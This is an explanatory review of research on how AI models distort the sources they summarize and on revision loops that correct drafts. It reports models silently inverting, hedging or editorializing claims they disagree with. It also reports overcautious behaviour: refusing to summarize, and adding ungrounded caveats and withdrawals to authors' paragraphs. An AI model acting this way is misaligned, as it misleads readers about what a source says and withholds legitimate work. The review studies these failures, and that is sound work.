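A model is most likely to mix its own doubts into a report when its training has taught it to treat the source's claim as false or harmful. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured how much this affects summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each about 264 words long and in the style of an institutional research announcement. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the second that they should sleep on their stomachs. Both present the claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions, so the wording gives a model no reason to trust one more.

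In 386 of the pairs, the objectionable claim is health misinformation, false science or a stereotype about a social group. Another 248 concern plain facts and mathematics, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. The remaining 306 concern contested questions in politics, history and science, where the researchers expected models to hold no firm position.

The researchers asked 22 models, some of which were different training stages of the same model, to summarize each document in one sentence. A judge model sorted the summaries into eight behaviours. The invented examples below are for a document that says a study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth.

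| Behaviour | Example | Counted as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
| Separate disclaimer | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: this contradicts established astronomy.] | Yes |
| Hedging | A study suggests that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely claimed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
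| Appended correction | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
| Reframing | This appears to be a parody of a research announcement. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
| Silent inversion | A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

To check the judge, five people labelled 100 of the summaries. Their majority verdict on whether a summary was faithful matched the judge's every time.

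The disclaimer counts as faithful because it keeps what the document states separate from what the AI makes of it. A reader who doesn't care about the AI's opinion can ignore the note and still have an accurate report. If the AI instead replaces "confirmed" with "suggests", the reader can't tell whether the study was tentative or the AI softened it, and can't recover the original word.

The boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. Like a disclaimer, an appended correction leaves the report readable, and it differs mainly in being marked off from the summary. Under the judge's instructions, "according to the document" also counts as hedging. That seems too strict, since the phrase only attributes the claim, and Rashkin and colleagues use almost the same words to test whether a claim is supported. The verb "claims" counts as hedging too, yet the instructions' example of a faithful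 disclaimer begins "The study claims". Some of the summaries counted as hedged in the study probably wouldn't mislead anyone.

### The FaithGap

The main measure in the study is the FaithGap:

> FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees with the source − share of faithful summaries when it disagrees

A gap of zero means a model is equally faithful to sources whether or not it agrees with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with, so its gap is 32.3 percentage points. The last column below shows how often a model faithfully summarized documents it disagreed with when the researchers added an instruction to be faithful.

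| Model | Agrees (%) | Disagrees (%) | FaithGap (points) | Disagrees, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0 | 66.7 | 32.3 | 75.5 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7 | 69.6 | 26.1 | 86.8 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 96.4 | 73.2 | 23.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1 | 78.6 | 20.5 | 96.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 83.2 | 15.8 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98.5 | 85.0 | 13.5 | 93.5 |
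| Gemma-3 12B | 97.4 | 86.7 | 10.7 | 80.1 |

All 22 models had a gap, and the smallest was 3.8 points. They summarized the agreeable documents almost perfectly, so the gap doesn't come from a lack of skill. It averaged 30.7 points for the misinformation and stereotypes, 16.8 for facts and mathematics, and about zero for the contested questions. Models seem to alter a source when they have a firm answer of their own, and more so when the claim is also harmful. Larger models generally had larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family.

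Models with similar gaps can affect readers very differently. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on disagreeable documents were outright refusals, which made up 19.4% of all its responses to those documents. A refusal is unhelpful, but the user can see it and isn't misled about the document. An intermediate version of Tulu-3 70B, with a gap of 31.2 points, silently reversed the meaning of 46.9% of the documents containing misinformation and stereotypes. The FaithGap counts a refusal and a reversal as equally bad, so it is a poor guide to how often readers would form a false belief about a source.

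Asking models to reason step by step before summarizing often made things worse, and the gap for Llama 3.1 70B grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to only 10.3% of the documents it disagreed with and 42.4% of those it agreed with. Its summaries often failed because they described the document as fabricated or satirical. The documents were fabricated for the experiment, so its suspicion was reasonable, but its task was to summarize them. An assistant that suspects a fake can report the document's claim and add its suspicion in a note.

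The researchers also tested 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, and between 37% and 46% of the seven models' summaries were unfaithful. Silent inversion fell to two cases in 4,592 responses, and hedging became the most common failure. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models soften the posts' claims instead of reversing them because the posts state them less forcefully than the institutional documents do. The strict definition of hedging probably also contributes, since "the post claims" is a fair way to introduce an anonymous post.

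### Where in training the gap appears

Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further to be a useful assistant. For four of the models, Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap at several stages of this further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The last stage rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to math problems.

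| Model | FaithGap after fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in every case, and the last stage did little to reduce it. The kind of failure also changed. Before DPO, Tulu-3 70B faithfully summarized 90.9% of the documents containing misinformation and stereotypes and reversed 6.2%. Afterward, it faithfully summarized 36.3% and reversed 46.9%. The researchers write that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible. But this model's hedging rose from 2.3% to 4.9%, so most of the silent reversals must have replaced faithful summaries.

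The proposed explanation is that DPO pairs often mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer. This would teach the model that misreporting a document is a much less serious mistake than repeating such a claim.

The evidence for this is mixed. When the researchers repeated the training without the safety-related examples, the gap on misinformation and stereotypes after DPO fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points. Safety training therefore contributes, but most of the gap has some other cause. They also tested a reward model released with Tulu 3, a program trained to score answers as a human rater might. It usually preferred the faithful answer on misinformation and stereotypes (78.6% of pairs), though less often than on contested questions (97.4%). On plain factual errors, it preferred the faithful answer in only 23.1% of pairs.

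The researchers repeated DPO on Tulu-3 8B with different preference pairs, which marked the faithful summary as the better one, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not test whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable.

### An instruction that banned disclaimers

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to report only what the document stated and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" of their own. Ten became more faithful to documents they disagreed with, one didn't change and four became less faithful. The median improvement was 8.8 points. GPT-4o improved the most, from 78.6% to 96.1%, but it still reversed a few claims without saying so. When a document stated that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous, GPT-4o wrote in its summary that researchers had found no evidence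 for this.

Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. The whole loss came from claims about social groups, where faithfulness fell from 86.9% to 60.6%, and claims about contested questions. Without the instruction, the model had often reported the stereotype and added a separate note disagreeing with it, which counts as faithful. The instruction banned all comments, including these notes. The model stopped adding them, but it often altered or avoided the claims instead of reporting them plainly.

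This doesn't always happen. The larger Gemma-3 27B used disclaimers even more often, and the same instruction raised its faithfulness from 85.0% to 93.5%. A safer instruction would probably ask for an accurate report first and allow a clearly separate note afterward. The study didn't test this, so the advice rests on one model's results when disclaimers were forbidden.

The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dates from February 2026, so current models may have larger or smaller gaps. The documents were also designed to look as credible as possible, and Zahraei and colleagues warn against treating their figures as estimates for everyday use.

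They also limit their argument to requests to report a source. If someone asks for a summary of a document that recommends drinking bleach, the assistant should report that recommendation, and it can add a warning in a disclaimer without changing the report. If someone asks whether to drink bleach, the assistant should tell them not to, whatever the document recommends.

Many questions combine the two. A 75-year-old who pastes in the supplement abstract and asks "Does this work?" wants to know what the trial found, and may also be deciding whether to take the supplement. Reporting only the fall of 4 mmHg and the warning about patients over 70 would be faithful to the abstract but would answer only part of the question. The assistant can also point out that the abstract mentions no comparison group and advise the reader to ask a doctor, as long as it doesn't attribute this advice to the abstract.

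### When caution goes too far

Models can also withdraw claims that nobody asked them to withdraw. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise each of 77 paragraphs so that it would hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers written before the release of ChatGPT, and the models saw only the paragraph they were revising. The researchers counted "ungrounded" qualifications, meaning caveats with no basis in that paragraph. A typical one states that the results "do not by themselves establish" some conclusion.

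The original paragraphs contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. Revisions by GPT-4o contained 0.02, those by Claude Opus 5.5 0.05, those by GPT-5.5 0.29, and those by GPT-6 Astra 0.94. GPT-6 Astra also softened 38% of the original claims and withdrew 7.9%, while no other model withdrew more than 1%.

The number of ungrounded qualifications the models added depended heavily on the request. When the researchers asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added any. When they asked for the paragraph to be made scientifically accurate, without mentioning review, GPT-6 Astra went back to adding 0.61 per 100 words. Asking it to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect of any single request. In another test, models reviewed the paragraph and then revised it. After one round, three recent GPT models had withdrawn 11 to 25% of the authors' claims, compared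 with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Belem and colleagues found that when models rewrite a text, they raise its certainty more often than they lower it, so the direction of the error seems to depend partly on what the user asks for. A developer who tries to reduce overstatement by telling a model to check every claim for accuracy could cause understatement instead.

Some of this retreat was justified. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from the revisions in which GPT-6 Astra had addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. An automatic tracker had marked most of these claims as withdrawn. Both students found that the revisions had changed 48 of the claims, and they agreed that 28 of these changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary.

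- Both considered 20 of the changed claims overstated or contradicted by the paper's results, and all 20 changes were warranted.
- Both considered four fully supported, and all four changes were unnecessary.
- Another 15 explained a result without being confirmed or refuted by it. Both students found six of these changes warranted and four unnecessary.

The students agreed that 18 of the changes were outright withdrawals, and none of these removed a claim that both considered supported. One warranted withdrawal removed an explanation based on the length of a model's inputs, because the paper had never separated length from other features of its datasets. One unnecessary change was to a claim that summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify research more than others do. The paper's readability scores confirm this, but GPT-6 Astra wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree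 of simplification". It had seen only one paragraph and assumed there was no other evidence.

The added caveats were less useful than the withdrawals. The students judged 60 caveats, 36 from GPT-6 Astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. A redundant caveat is true but adds nothing new for a careful reader. For example, if an answer already describes a 12-week trial of 212 adults with mild hypertension, there is little value in adding that the result "does not by itself establish an effect in other populations".

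Liao and colleagues studied editing, where the model helps authors improve their own claims. Reporting has a different standard. If a paper attributes a result to the length of the inputs, a summary that drops this explanation misreports the paper, even if the paper should have dropped it too. The summary can include the explanation, attribute it to the paper, and then note separately that the paper doesn't test it. A model that is good at spotting overstatement could be very useful for writing such notes.

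Extra caveats also make a text more tiring to read. Four PhD students read 20 paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had either polished or revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They rated the effort of reading at 2.55 out of 7 for the polished versions and 3.60 for the revised ones. Their rating of how certain the authors seemed was 4.35 out of 5 for the polished versions and 3.38 for the revised ones. All four students still answered every comprehension question correctly, so the caveats did not stop these experts from understanding the text.

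Two AI reviewers had the opposite preference, giving higher scores to the versions that addressed a reviewer's concerns. When the researchers removed only the ungrounded qualifications from such versions, overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 on a ten-point scale. Part of the drop may reflect lost content, because scores fell further when more words were removed. Still, a developer who trains an assistant on a judge model's ratings might be rewarding caveats that people would rather do without.

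### How readers respond to hedges

Even a well-placed hedge can fail if readers take it as much stronger or weaker than the writer intended. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when different phrases introduced it.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's | 8% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
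| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences mean little. The jump from 8% to 52%, however, is too large to be due to chance. People treated "not entirely sure" almost as if the AI had given no answer, although the phrase, read literally, is compatible with high confidence. An assistant should attach such a phrase only to the claim it doubts, because attaching it to the whole report on the supplement would lead many readers to disregard the size and length of the trial, which the assistant had reported correctly.

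It also seems to help if the AI presents the doubt as its own. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong ones. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Impersonal wording also makes it hard to tell whether the AI or the source is uncertain.

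Hedges are useful only if they appear on the right answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own computed confidence. For all three models tested, when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their confidence was still generally a less accurate guide than the model's own, so some information was lost even with well-matched explanations.

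These three studies concern doubt about whether an answer is true. They don't directly show how readers respond when an assistant restores a "may" from the source or admits it might have misread a passage. The results probably carry over to some extent, since readers see much the same words, but we can't assume that "the effect may not hold in patients over 70" would cut reliance to 4%.

Readers can also misjudge scope when an answer contains no hedge. "The supplement lowers blood pressure" is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category without a limiting word such as "some" or "most". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how different groups interpret such sentences. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine journals and wrote each as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests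 that"). Each participant saw every conclusion in one of the three forms and rated on five-point scales how broadly it applied, from only the people studied to all people, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

The participants were 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople judged the generics to be more broadly applicable and more credible than most of the scientists did. The two AI models rated them higher still, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. The models' ratings show that they associate generic wording with wide scope and strong evidence, but Peters and colleagues caution that such ratings don't reveal beliefs or intentions.

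An assistant that copies a paper's title exactly can still give a lay reader a broader conclusion than the paper supports. A scientist may read "The supplement lowers blood pressure" as shorthand for the result of one trial, while a layperson takes it to cover almost everyone. The assistant can avoid this by including the limits stated elsewhere in the paper: "In a 12-week trial, adults with mild hypertension who took the supplement had a mean fall of 4 mmHg in systolic pressure." This version tells the reader whom the result is about without adding "may" or expressing doubt.

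## Revising the answer to match the source

A developer can try to prevent distortion by telling the model to be accurate, or can let the model write a draft and then revise it to match the source. The instruction takes only one line in a prompt, so it makes sense to see first how well it works.

### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee tested such an instruction on six of the ten models in their study. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles. Two experts coded each text for the three shifts described earlier: to whole categories, the present tense and advice. A text with any of these broader forms counted as having a generalized conclusion.

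Overall, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the abstracts. They were 39 times as high for Llama 3.3 and 9 times for ChatGPT-4o, while summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

For the full articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize new studies for other experts. The test did not detect that the experts' summaries were more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, describes this as "nearly five times as likely", and the paper's abstract uses similar wording. This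 slightly exaggerates the result, because an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 55%, less than three times as many.

The researchers tried three prompts. One only asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves had one.

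| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all summaries of abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of such a conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The interval is wide, so the true effect could be small, but it is hard to read these results as support for the instruction.

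Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the prompt may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. They didn't test this, and other explanations are possible. The prompt didn't define inaccuracy, and "the treatment is effective" doesn't look like an error in the way that a wrong number does. If the prompt also made summaries longer, they had more room for broad claims, and the analysis didn't adjust for length. The researchers recommend asking for results in the past tense, which at least identifies the fault to avoid, but they didn't test that either.

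Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, worked better. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. This seems to contradict Belem and colleagues, who found that greedy decoding, which is much the same as temperature 0, made changes in certainty more common.

However, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broad a text's claims were, while Belem and colleagues measured how certain they sounded. Many of the broad claims that Peters and Chin-Yee counted contained hedges such as "may" and "suggests". "The supplement may lower blood pressure" is broader than the abstract in the running example, since it no longer refers to one trial, but it sounds less certain. Peters and Chin-Yee also had older models summarize whole abstracts, while Belem and colleagues had newer ones rewrite short findings. Neither study applied both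 measures to the same texts, so a low temperature might both narrow an answer's scope and make it sound more certain.

### Newer models, with and without the source

No one seems to have published a repeat of the accuracy prompt test on newer models. The closest work is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, in which Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied long reports that AI systems write from many web sources. They use "smoothing" to mean stating a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. To measure it, they extract a report's main conclusions. One model then collects supporting evidence from the cited documents, another collects evidence that limits or contradicts each conclusion, and a judge model rates the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5.

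The researchers then had two models answer 61 research questions under four conditions. The models either searched the web as usual or received the full text of the documents they had cited, with or without instructions to match their claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that the judge rated 3 or higher, the researchers' threshold for material overstatement.

| Condition | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
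|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone did much for Luna, but together they removed more than half of the overstated conclusions for both models. The changes were probably limited because the models had hardly read their sources, and a model can't restore a limitation that appears only on a page it never opened, whatever its instructions. Across a slightly larger set of reports, Luna had opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters.

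The improved conclusions often kept the same main point. For example, a report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without losing old skills originally concluded that protection for old knowledge "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although the cited documents included successful methods that freeze it. The revised conclusion still recommended protecting old knowledge but listed both frozen and soft methods as options.

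The percentages are probably too high, because a human annotator gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge had rated 3 or more. But the same judge scored all four conditions, so the differences between them are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The study doesn't overturn the earlier result on accuracy prompts, because it used different instructions and a different measure. It does undercut Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation to use Claude for summarizing science, because Claude Sonnet 5 overstated about twice as many conclusions as Luna.

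### Correcting a draft

Even in the best condition, the judge flagged between an eighth and a quarter of the conclusions. To catch those, a system has to check what the model actually wrote. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Compare each claim in the draft with the source and flag the distorted ones.
2. Find the passage that bears on each flagged claim.
3. Make the smallest edit that brings the claim into line with the passage.
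4. Check the whole answer again, including the sentences that didn't change.
5. Stop if nothing is flagged. Otherwise try again or escalate, which means passing the claim to another model, a person or a different remedy.

Much of this goes back to *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022). Its system starts from an answer a model wrote from memory and looks for web pages to support it. A language model first turns the answer into questions. If the answer states that airflow switches from one nostril to the other every 45 minutes during sleep, one question is how often the airflow switches. The system searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant four-sentence excerpt. The model then checks whether the answer and the excerpt imply the same reply to the question. If they do, nothing changes. If the excerpt gives two hours, the model picks out the words "45 minutes" and replaces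 them. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half of the text.

An assistant that reports on a known source can skip the web search and look for the passage in that source. The check for disagreement is the part most worth copying. When Gao and colleagues removed it, so that the model edited the answer after every excerpt, the model began to change claims the excerpts didn't address. For example, one answer said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The model changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water" based on an excerpt that described ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive marine species in general but didn't mention the starfish.

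The way a system phrases its search queries can also affect whether it finds evidence against a claim. When it searched with a whole sentence claiming that California grows the most peaches, it found an article that repeated the claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article that named South Carolina. The same can happen when searching within a single document. A query built from "the supplement works at any age" favours passages about the supplement working, while "What does the abstract report about age?" leads to the warning about patients over 70.

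The system also made mistakes. One answer correctly named NBC as the channel that had aired a television series from 1988, but the system found a page advertising reruns on another channel and changed NBC to that channel. In another case, the answer was that Homer Simpson needs only one hand to count to five because he has five fingers. The system corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. The fourth step of the loop exists because a correct edit can make a sentence elsewhere in the answer false.

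### Small edits or a full rewrite

A rewrite can match the source better than a few edits and still be a worse revision, because it may discard things that were right. Gao and colleagues therefore used two scores. Attribution is the share of sentences that pass the "according to the source" test. Preservation starts from how little the text has changed:

> preservation = intent × (1 − characters edited ÷ characters in the original)

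Here, intent is 1 if human raters judge that the revision fully keeps the original's purpose and 0 otherwise, and preservation can't fall below 0. The table compares how the system and two earlier ones, which make larger changes, revise answers to factual questions.

| System | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
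| LaMDA | 18.3% | 30.4% | 21.1% |

EFEC has the highest attribution, but it often achieved this by shortening the whole answer to one sentence or dropping the later sentences. The remaining text is easier to support, but the reader loses most of what the answer said. LaMDA's starting figures are lower because it uses its own search. Neither older system was designed to preserve the text, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. When the researchers edited 30 answers until every sentence had support, the preservation score was still 88%. Most of the errors didn't require large changes, so a better editor could improve on these systems considerably.

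*MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) puts tighter limits on edits. It corrects answers to questions about long conversation histories, and reviews only abstentions, answers to questions that call for a list, and answers longer than 20 words. The editing model can keep the answer or propose up to three replacements, each tied to an exact phrase that occurs only once. It must also cite the part of the conversation that justifies the change. Some edits have a length limit, such as six new words for a restored qualifier. A program checks these formal rules, and after two invalid proposals the system keeps the existing answer.

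Shi and Li compared this with two kinds of rewriting on 1,986 questions. Word overlap measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, and the judge score combines a judge model's ratings of accuracy, relevance and completeness. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Word overlap | Judge score | Additional model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before revision | 63.4 | 82.3 | 0 |
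| Revise three times | 48.2 | 77.7 | 5,958 |
| Critique, then rewrite | 62.0 | 86.0 | 5,958 |
| MemMend | 67.2 | 88.4 | 938 |

Revising three times made the answers worse. The overlap score fell, which extra words alone can cause, but the judge's ratings of accuracy and completeness fell too, so the model must have been damaging correct answers. Rewriting after a critique, however, improved the judge score, so rewriting isn't always harmful.

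In a separate experiment, Shi and Li varied only whether the model edited locally or rewrote the whole answer, and whether it had to cite the conversation. Local editing raised word overlap by 0.8 points and had no clear effect on the judge score. The citation requirement had no clear benefit on either measure. A program can confirm that a cited passage exists, but not that it supports the new wording. The strongest argument for small edits is therefore that they take less computation and let a person see exactly what changed.

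*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) applies local editing to single words in outdated news summaries. A detector scores each word for how likely it is to need changing, the system blanks out the highest-scoring words, and a diffusion language model fills the blanks. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill a gap using the text on both sides of it. In one example, a summary reports 1,800 battery fires and three deaths. After later updates, the system replaces those figures with 2,140 and eight and leaves the rest of the sentences unchanged.

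The fastest version adds less than half a second. On summaries of dialogues, a slower version that steers the model toward the source gave the most faithful results while keeping much of the draft. On news events, writing the summary again from scratch was more faithful than any repair, though it preserved less of the draft. That makes sense if later reports overturned much of the original story. Blanking out words is also poorly suited to fixing a missing caveat, because the draft may contain no wrong word.

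To find omissions, a check has to start from the source. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a model write questions about a document's key points and try to answer them from the summary. Any question it can't answer marks a gap. The model also writes questions about the summary and answers them from the document, which exposes contradictions. The gaps and contradictions become instructions for the next revision, and the process repeats until the scores pass a threshold or it reaches a limit on rounds. In the best cases, summaries that started out poor gained 84% in coverage scores and 47% in consistency scores. However, the coverage score counts answerable questions, which is what the revisions are meant to increase.

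### Who does the checking

The easiest checker to use is the model that wrote the draft. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) describe a method in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers them, and revises the draft to fit those answers. For example, the model listed Hillary Clinton when asked for politicians born in New York City, but correctly answered Chicago when asked separately where she was born.

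The procedure works better if the model can't see its draft while it answers the questions. In biographies written by the 2023 model Llama 65B, an automatic check found support for 55.9% of the facts in ordinary drafts. The figure rose to 60.8% when the model answered the questions with the draft in view and to 63.7% when it answered each one separately. It reached 71.4% when the model then compared each answer with the draft. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

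Dhuliawala and colleagues gave the model no source, so their figures concern accuracy, and the checks can only be as good as the model's memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without outside information, a model may confirm its own errors. More recently, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their own research reports and scored the results against experts' lists of what a good report should contain. The models gained very little from rereading the draft alone, with scores rising by 0.4 and 1.1 points. With the cited documents, scores rose by 4.1 and 9.7. With only the evidence that the smoothing check had extracted, they rose by 4.4 and 12.0, although this was a fifth of the text or less. These revised reports were at least twice as long as the drafts, so part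 of the gain may come from added material.

A different model can do the checking instead. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, use GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat as checkers and a third model, Qwen-Plus, as the editor. The checkers receive the start of the news article along with results from Wikipedia and a web search. Each rates every claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (fully contradicted). If the average rating for any claim is above 0.5, the editor changes that claim. The system repeats this for up to three rounds.

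Xie and Ni tested the system on 100 news summaries. It left all 43 faithful summaries untouched, but it also left most of the 57 distorted ones as they were. By a separate model's estimate, the probability that a distorted summary contradicted the reference fell only from 72% to 69%. When they replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3, the system made no edits. Xie and Ni call this high-precision editing, but a system that makes so few edits has little chance of damaging a faithful summary.

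Two design choices may explain the caution. If one checker scores a claim as certainly wrong and the other scores it as certainly right, the average is 0.5 and the claim stands. The checkers also receive only the first 2,000 characters of the article, so they can miss a contradiction further down. Three human raters scored the system's output higher than the originals for factual reliability, at 4.08 out of 5 compared with 3.72. But the system had changed only a small fraction of the summaries, so most of the pairs the raters compared should have been identical, and it's hard to see how the edits could have produced that difference.

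### Repairs, damage and new errors

A revision can fix a distorted claim, damage a correct one, or add a new error. Many studies report only the change in an average score, which hides how often each of these happens. A net gain of three correct claims could mean that three claims were fixed, or that ten were fixed and seven were damaged.

When Dhuliawala and colleagues had the model list people of a given profession born in a given city, the best version of their procedure cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 and the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. They call the loss of right names relatively small, but more than a third of them were lost, compared with three-quarters of the wrong ones. The loss was smaller in the biographies. Multiplying the number of facts by the share with support suggests that supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography,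 while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

How often an editor can damage sound claims without cancelling out its repairs depends on the checker. At the rates given earlier, Hobbs and Hinson's program would check 1,000 claims containing 100 distortions and flag 77 of the distortions, along with about 163 sound claims. Suppose an editor repairs 80% of the distortions it receives and damages 10% of the sound claims. It would fix about 62 claims and spoil 16, leaving 54 distortions instead of 100. If it damaged 38% of the sound claims it received, it would spoil as many as it fixed. The editor's ability to reread the passage and keep a sound claim unchanged is therefore almost as important as a good checker.

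### The supplement answer, revised

The running example has a short source, so a system can compare the full text with each claim.

| Draft claim | What the source supports | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| The supplement lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension. | An association, in adults with mild hypertension | The supplement was associated with lower blood pressure in adults with mild hypertension. |
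| The trial had 212 adults. | The same | No change |
| It lasted 12 weeks. | The same | No change |
| The supplement works at any age. | The effect may not hold in patients over 70 | The effect may not hold in patients over 70. |

Support rises from 0.5 to 1. Coverage rises from 0.4 to 0.8 because the revised answer includes the condition's mildness and the doubt about older patients. Only the size of the fall is missing. Adding "by a mean of 4 mmHg" would make the answer more useful, but it isn't needed to correct what was wrong.

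An editor could easily introduce a new error here. Writing "The trial had 212 adults under 70" would add an age limit to a correct claim, and the source gives no age limit for the trial. An editor who checked only the two flagged sentences would miss the mistake.

The final check should also cover anything that depended on the old wording. If the draft had ended with "so it should suit your mother, who is 78", that sentence would have to be cut too. It makes no claim about the trial that a checker could label, but it relies on "works at any age", which the correction removed.

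### When to stop

The evidence favours very few rounds of revision. Xie and Ni found that most summaries needed only one or two, and answers got worse when Shi and Li's model revised them three times. A reasonable rule is to accept an edit only if the source supports the new claim and no other claim has become worse, and to allow two attempts per claim.

After a second failure, the next step should depend on how strong the evidence against the claim is. Shi and Li's system keeps the existing answer, which is sensible if the distortion is only suspected, but a claim that the passage plainly contradicts can't stay. Xie and Ni's system returns its last version after three rounds even if that version still fails the checks, so a reader could receive a claim that the system has flagged as false. It would be better to remove the claim or pass it to a person.

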